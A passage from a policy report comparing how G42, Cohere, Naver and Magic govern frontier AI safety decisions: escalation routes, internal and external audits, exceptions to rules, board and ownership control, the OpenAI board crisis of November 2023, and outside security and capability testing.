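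At G42, a warning from an engineer could pass through four handovers: to the ambassador, the RAI Team, the Executive Council and then the board of directors. If 80% of serious warnings (an invented figure) got through each handover, only 41% would reach the board. The last handover may not cover dangerous models, because G42 lists reporting to the board among the Council's duties on staffing and incentives. The committees that approve projects don't depend on this chain, because they review the risk assessments themselves.

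The hotline, G42 Voice, lets employees raise concerns without going through the ambassador or the business unit. It is anonymous, an outside company runs it, and partners and other stakeholders can use it too. G42 also has a policy against retaliation and expects the Executive Council to make sure that staff have incentives to raise concerns. But G42 doesn't say who inside the company receives the reports. If a complaint about a project the chief executive favours went to a manager who reports to the chief executive, the caller would stay anonymous, but the warning might not reach anyone willing to act on it.

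Anonymity is also harder to preserve when the warning is technical. If only four people saw a test result, a detailed report about it narrows the possible sources to four. The problem would be worse at Magic, which has only about fifty employees, so a hotline could hardly keep anyone anonymous. A named director whom any engineer may call would probably be more useful there than a hotline.

Cohere has the shortest published route, which runs directly from the staff who conduct the final evaluations to the chief scientist. A chief scientist can presumably understand the evidence without help, so the same person is more likely to hold both formal and real authority at Cohere than at a company where directors decide. However, Cohere does not appear to give staff a route past the chief scientist. Its accountability provisions mainly cover documentation for customers, partners, governments and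 the public, such as evaluation results and guides to a model's limitations. If the chief scientist dismissed a serious warning, the chief executive and the board might never hear about it.

### What internal audit would add

Hotlines and reports work only if someone decides to speak up, whereas an internal auditor looks for warnings that nobody passed on. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines internal audit as a function that evaluates a company's risk management and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. A team that reviews its own work would not count, though people sometimes call that an internal audit too.

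Many companies, especially banks, organise risk management into three "lines". The first is the teams that make and sell the product. The second is specialists who help those teams manage risk and challenge them when necessary. The third is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

Naver has a similar "three-layer management and oversight system", with service teams in the first layer, the AI Safety Center in the second and the board in the third. Because the board is the third layer, the framework has no auditor to check the information the board receives from the layers below. Naver describes the Center as independent, but the Center also trains the service teams and guides their work. If it assessed how well they managed risk, it would partly be assessing its own advice.

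Much of an auditor's work could be routine checking of records. At Magic, an auditor could list when each large training run from the past year ended, when someone recorded its benchmark score, when the board heard about the score and when the next run began. The list would show whether the board heard about a score above the threshold late, or after the next run had started. At Naver, the auditor could compare the problems that service teams recorded with those that the working group sent to the board. At G42, the auditor could trace a sample of hotline reports to see where they stopped.

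An auditor can make checks like these without knowing whether a model can help someone make a virus. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, call them governance-level audits, which cover decision rights, escalation and the controls on overriding a rule. They rate these audits as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models. The findings also stay valid for longer, because reporting lines change less often than models and the techniques for getting around their safeguards.

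A governance-level audit can miss a great deal. If Magic's engineers ran a poor test and reported the result within the hour, the dates would show only that they reported promptly. To find the flaw in the test, the auditor would need technical help and access to the model, which creates another way for secrets to leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists and give them only the access they need.

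The timing of audits is another difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company moving at that pace could release three between annual audits. They also consider quarterly and continuous audits, but frequent audits take time from the staff who build and test the models. A sensible compromise would be an annual review of the whole system, plus a quick check of the records whenever a model passes a threshold.

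Schuett also warns that managers can capture their auditors. Auditors who depend on the chief executive for their budget, salary and promotion may soften their reports. Even an independent auditor can do little more than inform the board, so the function's usefulness depends on the directors who read its findings. But an auditor with direct access to the board would be a natural contact for whistleblowers, which Schuett counts among the function's main benefits. This would help at Magic and Cohere, neither of which appears to have a confidential reporting channel.

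G42 is the only one of the four that has clearly promised audits of its own governance. When it announced its framework, G42 said it would "conduct internal governance audits" as well as annual external reviews. Its transparency report eight months later describes the external audits but doesn't identify who does the internal ones or whether they report to the board. The internal auditors could be an independent function of the kind Schuett has in mind, or the RAI Team reviewing its own records.

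Version 2.0 of Naver's framework doesn't mention internal audit, and Magic's and Cohere's published arrangements don't seem to include it either. This is common in the industry. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed a zero for internal audit.

The remedy depends on the company. In an earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett argued that large technology companies should have their existing audit teams cover AI, while research labs, which usually have no such team, need to create one. Naver, as a listed corporation, very likely has auditors already and could give them the AI Safety Center's records. Magic is too small to need an audit department, but its board could hire an outside auditor for a few days every six months, which would cost very little compared with a large training run.

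### Exceptions and amendments

Even if a warning reaches the right person and a rule clearly applies, the company may be able to make an exception for that case or permanently amend the rule.

G42 is the only one of the four with a published procedure for exceptions. A business leader who expects to depart from the group's Responsible AI Policy must ask for explicit approval in advance. G42 assesses the request under its general risk management framework. It can grant an exception for a fixed period, and someone must take responsibility for bringing the project back into compliance by the time the exception expires.

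G42's procedure for exceptions is useful because, without one, people often break the rules without telling anyone. A written request leaves a record that an auditor can find, and an expiry date means someone has to look at the problem again. But G42 doesn't say who grants the exception. If the head of a division could approve requests from managers in the same division, the procedure wouldn't restrain them much. G42 also doesn't mention a limit on renewals. A six-month exception renewed twice would last eighteen months, longer than many models stay in use.

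G42's procedure for exceptions may not cover its most important safety rules, which are in the Frontier AI Safety Framework. G42 describes exceptions only for its Responsible AI Policy, a separate document. On a strict reading, nobody can waive the duty to pause development when protection against theft is inadequate. It could also be that G42 hasn't yet decided what to do when a business leader asks for such a waiver.

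Magic doesn't appear to have a procedure for exceptions, but it has a rule for amendments. It may raise its coding threshold if public evidence shows that models above the current one can spread freely without a significant risk of catastrophe, and it may change the benchmarks it uses. Magic's board must approve either change, "with input from external security and AI safety advisers". This requirement is stronger than G42's, because the people who want to keep training can't change the threshold on their own.

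There are good reasons to let Magic raise the threshold. If anyone could download models that scored 70% and those models had caused no serious harm, halting development at 50% would hold Magic back without making the public much safer. But the board could also use this power to avoid a halt. If a model scored 55% before the tests for dangerous capabilities were ready, the board could raise the threshold to 60% the same day. Magic requires the board to hear from advisers first, but not to follow their advice. A waiting period of perhaps thirty days between approving a higher threshold and applying it would make it much harder to avoid a halt this way. Magic should also make clear that the board must approve changes to the rest of the policy, such as deleting the promise to halt, because the current requirement covers only thresholds and benchmarks.

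Under G42's February 2025 framework, the Frontier AI Governance Board proposes changes to the framework and the Executive Leadership Committee approves them. By October 2025, G42 had given its new RAI Executive Council final approval over responsible AI policies, so it is no longer clear which body would approve a change to the frontier framework. G42 will need to settle this before a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, because it has promised to respond by adding a more advanced threshold and stronger safeguards to the framework, which will set the limits for the next model.

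Cohere doesn't name who approves changes to its framework or give a procedure for exceptions. It may not often need exceptions, because the chief scientist can already decide that a regression isn't "significant", which has the same effect as waiving the rule and leaves less of a record.

Naver has not published a procedure for exceptions or amendments. Its board has the final say over AI safety, which presumably includes changes to the framework. In July 2026, Naver dropped its instruction not to deploy certain high-risk systems, but it didn't say whether the board had voted on the change.

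## Who appoints, overrules and replaces the decision-makers

A safety officer who can refuse a launch has little power if the chief executive can replace them with someone more agreeable. Similarly, a board can restrain a chief executive only if the chief executive doesn't control it. Of the four companies, only Naver gives the final say in writing to a body that can dismiss its chief executive. At Cohere, G42 and Magic, the chief executive could probably launch a model over the safety staff's objections unless the board stepped in.

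### How close the deciders are to the models

Cohere's chief scientist, whose main job is presumably to improve the models alongside the staff who build and test them, also decides whether a model is ready. A good scientist has a reputation to protect and won't want to release a bad model, but this is a much weaker safeguard than preventing a bank's head of trading from influencing the risk officer's job or bonus.

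It is also unclear who the chief scientist is. The Logic, citing the news site BetaKit, reported that Phil Blunsom held the post until Cohere promoted him to chief technology officer. Cohere hired Joelle Pineau, the former head of Meta's Fundamental AI Research group, as chief AI officer. It doesn't appear to have announced a new chief scientist, but its framework still assigns the decision to that post. The authority may have moved with Blunsom, passed to Pineau or gone back to the chief executive, Aidan Gomez. Either Blunsom or Pineau would understand the test results but would also share responsibility for the models' success.

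Executives' shares add to the conflict. Cohere is raising money at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, so an executive who owned, for illustration, 0.1% of the company would hold about C$36 million. A delay that reduced Cohere's value by 2% would cost that executive about C$700,000. A serious accident could cost much more, which is a reason for caution, but it may never happen, while the cost of a delay is immediate.

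G42 had a more obvious conflict of interest when it launched its framework. Andrew Jackson led the Frontier AI Governance Board, which would investigate G42's models for breaches of the safety rules. G42 described him as both its chief responsible AI officer and the chief executive of Inception, its AI subsidiary, so he was also responsible for the success of an AI business.

By February 2026, Jackson's title had become group chief AI officer (Mid-East.Info, 2026). Mid-East.Info didn't mention Inception, so he has probably given up his post there. Fabrice Ciais is now group vice-president for responsible AI. Having a senior person who works mainly on responsible AI helps, but a vice-president usually has less standing than a chief officer. If Ciais reports to Jackson, the person who checks the models answers to the person who leads the company's work on AI. G42 hasn't said whether either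 of them sits on the committee that approves frontier models.

Naver has moved its safety staff further from the people who build its models. Its earlier Future AI Center reported directly to the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, and had about 100 members, according to The Asia Business Daily. The head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center ran the Future AI Center, which was responsible for advancing the technology as well as making it safer. The new AI Safety Center is part of the chief corporate responsibility officer's organisation, which doesn't sell AI services.

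The new center may have to go through another officer to reach the chief executive, whom the old center could reach directly. The change is still probably an improvement, because a manager with targets for both progress and safety will be tempted to put off safety work when a deadline approaches. The responsibility officer presumably still answers to Choi, however, so the center is independent of the product teams but not of the chief executive.

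Magic is probably too small for anyone on its staff to be independent in this sense, so it would have to find someone independent on its board of directors or outside the company.

### Who owns the companies and sits on their boards

| Company | Known owners | Known directors | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Founders and venture investors, including CapitalG | None published, as far as is apparent | Founders' stakes and votes; the whole board |
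| Cohere | Founders, venture investors, Nvidia and others; Canada and Germany plan to join | All three founders, as of April 2025, and investors | Founders' stakes and votes; the board after the merger |
| Naver | Dispersed: pension funds, other institutions and individuals | Founder Lee Hae-jin (chair), Choi and independent directors | Few, since it is a listed company |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, the American investment firm Silver Lake, Microsoft and others | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan (chair) and Microsoft's Brad Smith, among others | Size of most stakes; how the board votes |

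A founder's share of a company's votes can differ greatly from their share of its ownership. If a founder owns 20% of a company and their shares carry ten votes each while everyone else's carry one, the founder holds 71% of the votes (200 of every 280) and can choose the directors alone. Many technology companies have shares like these. Neither Magic nor Cohere appears to have published whether it has them, so founder control is plausible at both companies but not established.

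**Magic** has disclosed the least. Its co-founder Eric Steinberger is chief executive, and it has raised several hundred million dollars from investors who may well have board seats or veto rights over certain decisions. Because Magic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can weigh its public purpose against profit. This would help a director who wanted to delay a model but feared a complaint from investors. But shareholders elect the directors, so a founder with most of the votes could replace that director.

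**Cohere's** founders have at least a strong position on its board. Pasricha's organisation chart *Cohere*, last updated in April 2025, listed Gomez and his co-founders Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst as directors, along with Martin Kon, then Cohere's president, and the investor Jordan Jacobs. Another investor, Patrick Pichette of Inovia Capital, was due to join later that year. If the board had seven members, the three founders would need only one more vote for a majority.

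*‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Cohere was seeking C$7 billion at a C$35.7 billion valuation, which would dilute its founders' ownership. The new investors would own between 16% and 20% of the company, depending on whether the valuation already includes their money. Whether founders keep control through such a round often depends on whether they have extra votes.

Two governments are also becoming shareholders. As the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) set out in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, the country will invest up to C$1.6 billion alongside Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the German retailer Schwarz Group. This would buy roughly 4% of Cohere. Canada describes the investment as commercial, but its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told Soltys (2026) in *Why Canada invested in Cohere* that such stakes are part of a strategy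 to keep leading AI companies in the country. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the opposition Conservatives have asked the government to release the terms.

Germany plans to buy a symbolic one-euro stake in Cohere that would give it special rights. Knauth (2026) reported in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* that the finance ministry had approved the stake and that the government was considering a larger one. In return, Cohere commits to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. When it agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, Cohere (2026) also promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty".

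Canada and Germany may gain real influence over Cohere, but the guarantees made public so far concern where the company works and invests. A right to stop Cohere from moving its researchers to California, for example, would not help a chief scientist stop a dangerous launch. The two governments could still raise safety concerns informally, and Cohere would have good reason to listen because it sells to governments. They might also press for a faster launch, since both want a competitor to the American companies.

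**Naver** has no controlling shareholder. In 2025, its largest shareholder was South Korea's National Pension Service, with around 9%, while Naver's founder, Lee, held just under 4%. Lee returned to the board as chair in March 2025, seven years after leaving. He probably has much more influence than his stake alone would give him, since he built the company and leads the board's discussions, but he can't outvote the other shareholders.

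South Korean law requires independent directors to make up a majority of the board at a listed company of Naver's size. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), the law doesn't generally require companies to appoint AI specialists as directors or set up an AI committee, so the independent directors may know little about AI. The composition of Naver's risk management committee is especially important because the committee can decide AI safety questions on the board's behalf. Naver's safety framework does not appear to specify how many committee members must be independent, or to require any of them to understand AI.

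**G42**'s owners are closely tied to the state. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the country's president. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Smith can ask questions and object, but a single director can't normally block a decision. Microsoft's influence probably comes more from the technology it supplies, and from the assurances that the American and Emirati governments sought around the deal, than from Smith's vote.

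State-linked owners could make a halt easier because, unlike a venture fund, they don't need to sell their shares within a few years. But the Emirates has made AI a national priority, so Sheikh Tahnoon may have reasons beyond profit to continue, and it is hard to imagine a G42 executive overruling him.

### When the safety officer says no

Suppose each company plans to launch a model on Monday. On the Friday before, the officer responsible for the model's safety finds that it can carry out a damaging cyberattack with little human help, and that a reliable safeguard will take six weeks to build. The officer says the model must not ship, but the chief executive has promised it to an important customer and insists on launching it.

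| Company | Who wins on paper | How the chief executive could still launch | Who could reverse that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Chief scientist | Take back the delegated authority, or replace the chief scientist | Board of directors |
| G42 | The committee or team that refuses approval | Change the committees or their powers | Board of directors, led by its chair |
| Naver | Board of directors, if it hears about the dispute | Launch without taking the dispute to the board | Board of directors |
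| Magic | Nobody stated; probably the chief executive | Give the order | Board of directors |

At **Cohere**, the chief scientist's decision initially prevails over Gomez's, but Gomez may be able to reverse it later. He delegated the authority, and whoever delegates a decision can normally take it back. Cohere doesn't publish any limit on this, such as a notice period or a duty to inform the board. If Gomez did take the decision back, the chief scientist could resign, customers might find out, and Gomez would become personally responsible for whatever the model did next. These consequences might well deter a reckless launch, but they would be less likely to deter one that Gomez sincerely believed was safe.

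The facts might also favor Gomez over the chief scientist. If the new model did no worse than its predecessor on Cohere's existing tests, Gomez could argue that it had passed the bright line and that the chief scientist was the one departing from the framework.

**G42's** officer has more support, because the group chief executive, Peng Xiao, would have to persuade or replace a committee as well as the responsible AI team. But the RAI Executive Council above them gets its authority from him, so he could probably ask it to rewrite the committee's powers or appoint new members. This would take longer and leave more evidence than overruling one officer, and it might give someone time to alert the board. Xiao would be unwise to try it if he thought Sheikh Tahnoon disagreed.

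At **Naver**, neither the safety center nor the chief executive, Choi, has a published veto. The board decides, so the outcome depends on whether the dispute reaches it before Monday. If it does, Choi is in a much weaker position than Gomez or Xiao. Under Korean law, the board normally appoints the chief executive and can remove her by majority vote, though removing her from the board itself requires two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. She can't dismiss the directors. If the dispute doesn't reach the board in time, she could probably launch the service anyway. Naver could prevent this by requiring board approval whenever the safety center objects.

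At **Magic**, no officer has a stated power to enforce the policy, so the chief executive, Steinberger, could probably go ahead with a disputed launch unless the directors intervened. If he has most of the votes, he could replace directors who opposed him. If he doesn't, investors could join other directors to stop the launch, although the investors are at least as likely to support it.

The last column lists the board for every company, but few boards meet over a weekend to discuss a product launch. Directors would have about two days to learn of the dispute, understand it and agree on a response. A rule that automatically delayed the launch until the board had met would help the officer more than a general right of appeal.

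### Is founder control good or bad for safety?

The main argument against founder control is that nobody can stop the founder. An independent director can ask why the company skipped a test, but a founder who picks the directors can ignore the question or replace the director who asked it. The founder is also likely to believe in the product more than anyone else, after years of persuading investors and employees to believe in it.

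However, a founder with control can also stop training immediately. Steinberger could probably halt a run at Magic with one message. A chief executive without control might have to convince directors who represent investors, and those investors could dismiss a chief executive who left expensive chips idle for three months.

These arguments can be compared with a little arithmetic. Take only the cases in which a company really should stop. Let *f* be the share of them in which the founder would choose to stop. Without founder control, suppose the board would force a stop in a share *s* of the cases the founder got wrong, but would also reverse a share *r* of the founder's correct decisions to stop, because of pressure from investors. The company then stops in this share of cases:

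f × (1 − r) + (1 − f) × s

Under founder control, it stops in a share *f* of cases. The board therefore improves safety only if (1 − f) × s is greater than f × r. The table uses invented figures of 30% for *s* and 10% for *r*.

| Arrangement | Founder would stop in 50% of cases | Founder would stop in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Founder controls the company | 50% | 90% |
| Board can order a stop or reverse one | 60% | 84% |
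| Either can stop; both must agree to continue | 65% | 93% |

An ordinary board can make things worse when the founder is very cautious, because it has few mistakes to correct and may overrule good decisions. But outsiders can't observe how cautious a founder really is. A founder who sounds cautious when the company is small may become less so after raising a billion dollars, and the strong reason not to rely on founder control is that nobody else would then have the power to respond.

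The arrangement in the last row does best in both columns because it gives the board the power to stop but not to restart. It would also cause more unnecessary halts, which this calculation ignores, and a stubborn director could keep a harmless model off the market for months. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for the small number of models that pass a danger threshold. Magic is closest to this arrangement, since its board must approve any increase in the coding threshold. Magic could add a rule that neither the chief executive nor the board may end a halt alone.

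### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board's written powers may have little effect if staff and investors side with the chief executive. In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who had no controlling stake. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Someone designing an independent check on an AI company might have chosen a similar structure.

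On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as board chair and resigned from the company. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to join them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the employees' letter although he had been one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. Many employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

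Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the directors who had voted against Altman, left the board. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman throughout, but the employees and Microsoft could have taken away most of what made the company valuable.

This episode suggests that taking votes away from founders won't solve the problem alone, since Altman won without them. It also supports part of the case for founder control, because investors and employees with shares put enormous pressure on the board. But a founder's votes would have offered only partial protection, because they prevent a dismissal but don't make employees stay or oblige a partner to keep providing computers.

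The comparison is limited because the board wasn't trying to stop a particular model. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave employees very little explanation. If they had shown that a model could help people build a biological weapon, and had asked for a six-week delay instead of dismissing a popular leader, many more employees might have supported them.

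Poor information weakened the board well before the vote. Toner later said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board that learns about products only after their launch can hardly decide whether to release them, so it has only the much cruder power to dismiss the chief executive.

A similar revolt would affect the four companies differently. At Magic, twenty departures would remove around 40% of the staff, so the board would find it very hard to act against a popular founder. Cohere is larger, but its research still depends on a limited number of specialists whom competitors would gladly hire. Naver's board is in the best position because the company also earns money from search, shopping and payments, and could survive losing much of its AI team. G42's owners could cover the financial losses fairly easily but might not be able to replace the researchers.

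### Evidence from bank risk officers

Banks offer evidence on whether a powerful internal overseer makes a company safer. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. They used public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was.

The index covers whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with banking experience and how often the committee met. Relative pay gives a rough idea of the risk officer's status, since one who earns 60% as much as the chief executive is probably harder to ignore than one who earns 10%.

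Ellul and Yerramilli then compared the index with each bank's tail risk, or exposure to very large losses, measured as the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

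These results suggest that risk officers with high standing can do some good without ruining the business. But the study doesn't prove that they made the banks safer. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, and the study could then attribute the effect of the board's caution to the officer. Using the previous year's score and adjusting for differences between banks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

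Banks also differ considerably from AI developers. Banks have decades of data on loan losses, and their regulators can inspect them and order them to change. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, which gives the board a financial reason to support the risk officer. If someone used a model from Magic or G42 to start an epidemic, almost all the harm would fall on people who own no shares in either company. An AI company's board may therefore value its safety officer less than a bank's board values its risk officer, even if the danger is greater.

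A decision-maker at an AI company can also more easily have standing without independence, or the reverse, than one at a bank. Cohere's chief scientist would probably do well on the index's questions about rank and pay, because the job is senior and AI researchers are well paid. But the chief scientist also helps develop the models under review, whereas a bank's chief risk officer doesn't design its trading strategies. Naver's AI Safety Center has the opposite problem, because it is further from the product teams but may lack the status to delay something the chief executive wants. G42 could improve on both by giving Ciais, or whoever leads responsible AI, a rank equal to Jackson's and requiring the board's consent to dismiss them. Magic could give one independent director the power to delay a launch until the full board had met.

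## What outside reviewers are asked to do

Outside reviewers don't depend on the chief executive for a salary or promotion, so they could provide some of the independence that safety staff at these companies lack. How much they provide depends on what the company lets them see and what it must do when they find a problem. All four companies involve outsiders in some way, but only G42 has promised an external audit of whether it follows its own rules.

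"External review" can mean at least four different jobs:

| Kind of review | What the outsider sees | What the outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a framework | The written rules | Whether the rules are sensible |
| Security testing | Software, networks and sometimes the package that contains the model | Whether an attacker could break in |
| Dangerous-capability testing | The model, ideally before release | Whether it could help someone cause serious harm |
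| External audit | Records and staff | Whether the company followed its rules |

A company can pass one of these reviews and fail another. Experts might praise a developer's framework, and security testers might try to steal its model and fail, but neither result shows whether the model could help someone design a virus. That requires a separate test. If the test found that the model could, an auditor would still have to check whether the developer then withheld it as the framework required.

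### Comments on the rules

When G42 (2025) announced its framework, it credited METR and SaferAI with helping to shape its governance and its strategies for reducing risk. This is the clearest sign at any of the four companies that outsiders changed something important, but G42 didn't say which provisions they suggested or what advice it rejected.

Cohere thanked researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI and society, for reviewing its framework. Their influence on it is hard to judge. They may have urged Cohere, without success, to add thresholds for catastrophic risks, or they may have been more interested in discrimination and privacy. Cohere could thank them without having taken their advice, so the acknowledgement does not mean that they endorsed the framework.

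Naver worked with outside academics on its ethics consultation process rather than on a safety framework. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN* reported that experts including the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative helped make the consultation usable by the teams that plan services. Naver has since extended it to cover safety, so the academics probably had some lasting influence on how its services reach the public.

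Magic's board must hear from outside advisers whenever it plans to raise the coding threshold. The provisions that METR quotes don't specify who chooses the advisers or whether anyone outside the company will see their advice, so the public might never know if they objected. Publishing the advice alongside the new threshold would make it harder for the board to ignore.

Companies normally choose who comments on their draft frameworks, and none of these four has said whether it paid its reviewers. The reviewers' comments can't block a launch. The main limitation of this kind of review is that reviewers see only the framework's text and usually finish around the time the company has to start following it.

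### Security testing

Cohere has the most developed arrangements for outside security testing, which suits a company that sells software to banks and governments. Before a significant model release, independent specialists carry out a penetration test, attacking the product as a criminal might and reporting the weaknesses they find. They test the containers, the software packages in which Cohere delivers its models, where a single flaw could expose many organisations.

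Cohere presumably picks and pays the testers. It doesn't promise to publish their reports, and it has a good reason to keep the details private until customers have installed a fix. A bad result affects the launch, because Cohere fixes vulnerabilities to make sure the model is secure enough to release. But the testers have no veto, and Cohere decides which flaws it must fix before release. It doesn't define a "significant" release, so a smaller update could go out without a new test.

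Cohere also has a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities. In an open bounty programme, researchers decide whether to take part, so the company can't pick only friendly ones. But they usually see only what they can reach from outside.

Naver runs a bug bounty too. Digital Today reported that valid reports fell by 77.2% over five years, which Naver's 2025 security white paper presented as a sign of better security. The drop could also be due to lower rewards or fewer people looking for bugs. The figure covers Naver's services in general, so it is only weak evidence about its AI models.

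Security testing doesn't address what a model might do for an authorised user. A penetration test could find no problems with a model that would help a bank employee make a pathogen, because the employee is allowed to use the model and doesn't need to break in.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

None of the four companies clearly promises that outsiders will test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. They use outside testers at their own discretion, or ask outsiders for advice on tests their own staff run.

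What testers can learn also depends on the access they get. Suppose a tester asks a model for malware 200 times through the ordinary customer interface, and it refuses every time. The safeguards have held up against those requests, but a thief who stole the weights could probably train the refusals away. To find out what the thief would gain, the tester needs a version of the model without the refusals. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI was the only one of the twelve companies to specify what access outside reviewers would get.

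Cohere is the most specific of the four companies about who might do the testing. Its red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, "may include" outside parties such as NIST, the American standards agency, and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. Cohere could also run every exercise with only its own staff. The exercises use realistic business cases, so participants would probably not test whether the model helps with biological weapons.

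Cohere says it corrects any regressions that red teaming reveals before it deploys a model, so outside findings can affect what it releases. But the bright line would still allow Cohere to launch a model in which an outsider had found a serious weakness if the previous model had the same weakness.

Researchers can also study Cohere's models after release. Cohere offers some researchers subsidised access through a grant programme, and it submits its public models to outside benchmarks and red-teaming exercises. These researchers may be freer to publish their findings than testers under contract, but they study the models after customers already have them.

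G42 will ask outside experts for advice on testing capabilities and safeguards, but only "as deemed appropriate", according to Stelling and colleagues. In its transparency report, G42 described outside assessments, including third-party red teaming, as vital for finding risks early, but it didn't name a tester or give a result. G42 also uses "independent" for an internal group, calling its own Review Committee "an independent evaluation body".

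G42 also has an X-Risks Leaderboard, which compares AI models on tests of cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard is useful, but it isn't an external review of G42, because G42's subsidiary Inception built the tests. It would come closer to one if outsiders repeated the tests on G42's models and published any differences.

In April 2024, Naver held its first Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, in which participants tried to provoke harmful responses in seven areas, including cyberattacks, disinformation and bias. Biological weapons weren't a separate area, although Naver's framework, published two months later, used biochemical weapons as its example of a special-purpose danger. A challenge like this is good at finding harmful answers that ordinary users could get, but much worse at measuring whether a model would help a trained biologist, because few participants could tell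 whether the advice was correct.

Under version 2.0 of its framework, Naver consults independent experts during safety evaluations and "key decision-making processes" (NAVER, 2026). Their advice could be valuable if they see test results before a launch. But Naver doesn't name the experts, specify which decisions they advise on, or promise to publish their advice. Naver also works with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, but it describes the purpose as taking part in global discussions and sharing its experience. The institute may also test Naver's models, but the framework doesn't require Naver to submit them.

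An outside test would have been especially useful in December 2025, when Naver's cloud subsidiary released two HyperCLOVA X models for anyone to download, because it couldn't take them back. In its announcement, Naver cited benchmarking by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluation company, to show that the larger model performed comparably to leading global models, but it didn't mention any outside safety testing. Both models are fairly small, so the danger may well have been low.

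Magic's external advisers may help its engineers run the coding benchmarks that trigger its policy. Magic probably needs them least for this, because its engineers know a lot about code and the benchmarks' methods are public. Outsiders would be more useful in running the later tests for biological weapons, where Magic's staff are likely to have less expertise. Magic promises expert input into the design of those tests but doesn't appear to promise that outsiders will run them or check the results.

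### Auditing whether the company kept its rules

G42's promise of an annual audit is the strongest outside-review provision of the four companies. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for external audit, the highest mark of the twelve companies, and gave Cohere 25%. The same caution applies to this mark as to G42's others, because SaferAI helped write the framework.

G42 describes the annual review in two ways. According to the framework, as quoted by METR, the review is meant to ensure the document's "adequacy" and compare G42's practices with industry standards. In its announcement, G42 promised annual external reviews "to ensure compliance". A reviewer could judge the framework's adequacy largely by comparing it with those of other developers, without seeing internal records, but would need to know what G42 had done with its models to judge compliance. G42 may intend the same reviewer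 to judge both.

G42's October 2025 transparency report doesn't name an auditor or mention a completed audit. G42 wrote that it "will conduct" annual external governance audits, and it listed external auditing among 23 initiatives that were under way or scheduled. It also planned to align with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Outside bodies can certify companies against this standard, but a company can align with it without being audited.

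The report came eight months after G42's framework, so the first annual audit wasn't yet overdue. G42 had scheduled "external collaboration" for the phase that began after twelve months, in February 2026.

The transparency report fulfilled another of G42's promises, but G42 wrote it, so it isn't an external review. It describes committees and procedures in detail and reports that 92% of full-time employees had completed basic AI training, but it doesn't give test results for any particular model against the biological or cyber thresholds. G42 should have had an internal report to summarise, because its framework requires one on capability evaluations at least every six months.

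An audit of G42 would be quite practical because its Model Repository tracks every model from the design phase onwards, along with risk assessments and tests. An auditor could choose five models and check whether the right committee reviewed each one before development and again before launch. The auditor should also compare the repository with records of computer use, because a team that wanted to avoid review might not have registered its model.

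G42 hasn't said who will choose the auditor. Managers could capture an external auditor who wants repeat business just as they could an internal one, so it would be better for the board to appoint the auditor for a fixed term of, say, three years. METR and SaferAI have relevant expertise, but they would be poor choices to judge the framework's adequacy because they would partly be assessing their own advice. They would be less conflicted if they checked only whether G42 followed the framework.

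It is also unclear whether anyone outside G42 would see the findings. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed promises to let outside evaluators report without interference. A company could therefore receive a critical report and publish only the favourable parts.

An annual audit would come too late to block most launches. If G42 broke its rules when it launched a model in March, and the auditor arrived the following February, customers would have had the model for eleven months. The audit could still discourage violations if managers expected the findings to reach the board or the public.

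### The record so far

| Company | Outside work with a named reviewer or event | Outside work described only in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | METR and SaferAI helped to draft the framework | Annual audits, third-party red teaming, and expert advice on tests and safeguards |
| Cohere | Two research organisations commented on the framework | Penetration tests, a bug bounty, and red teaming that may include outsiders |
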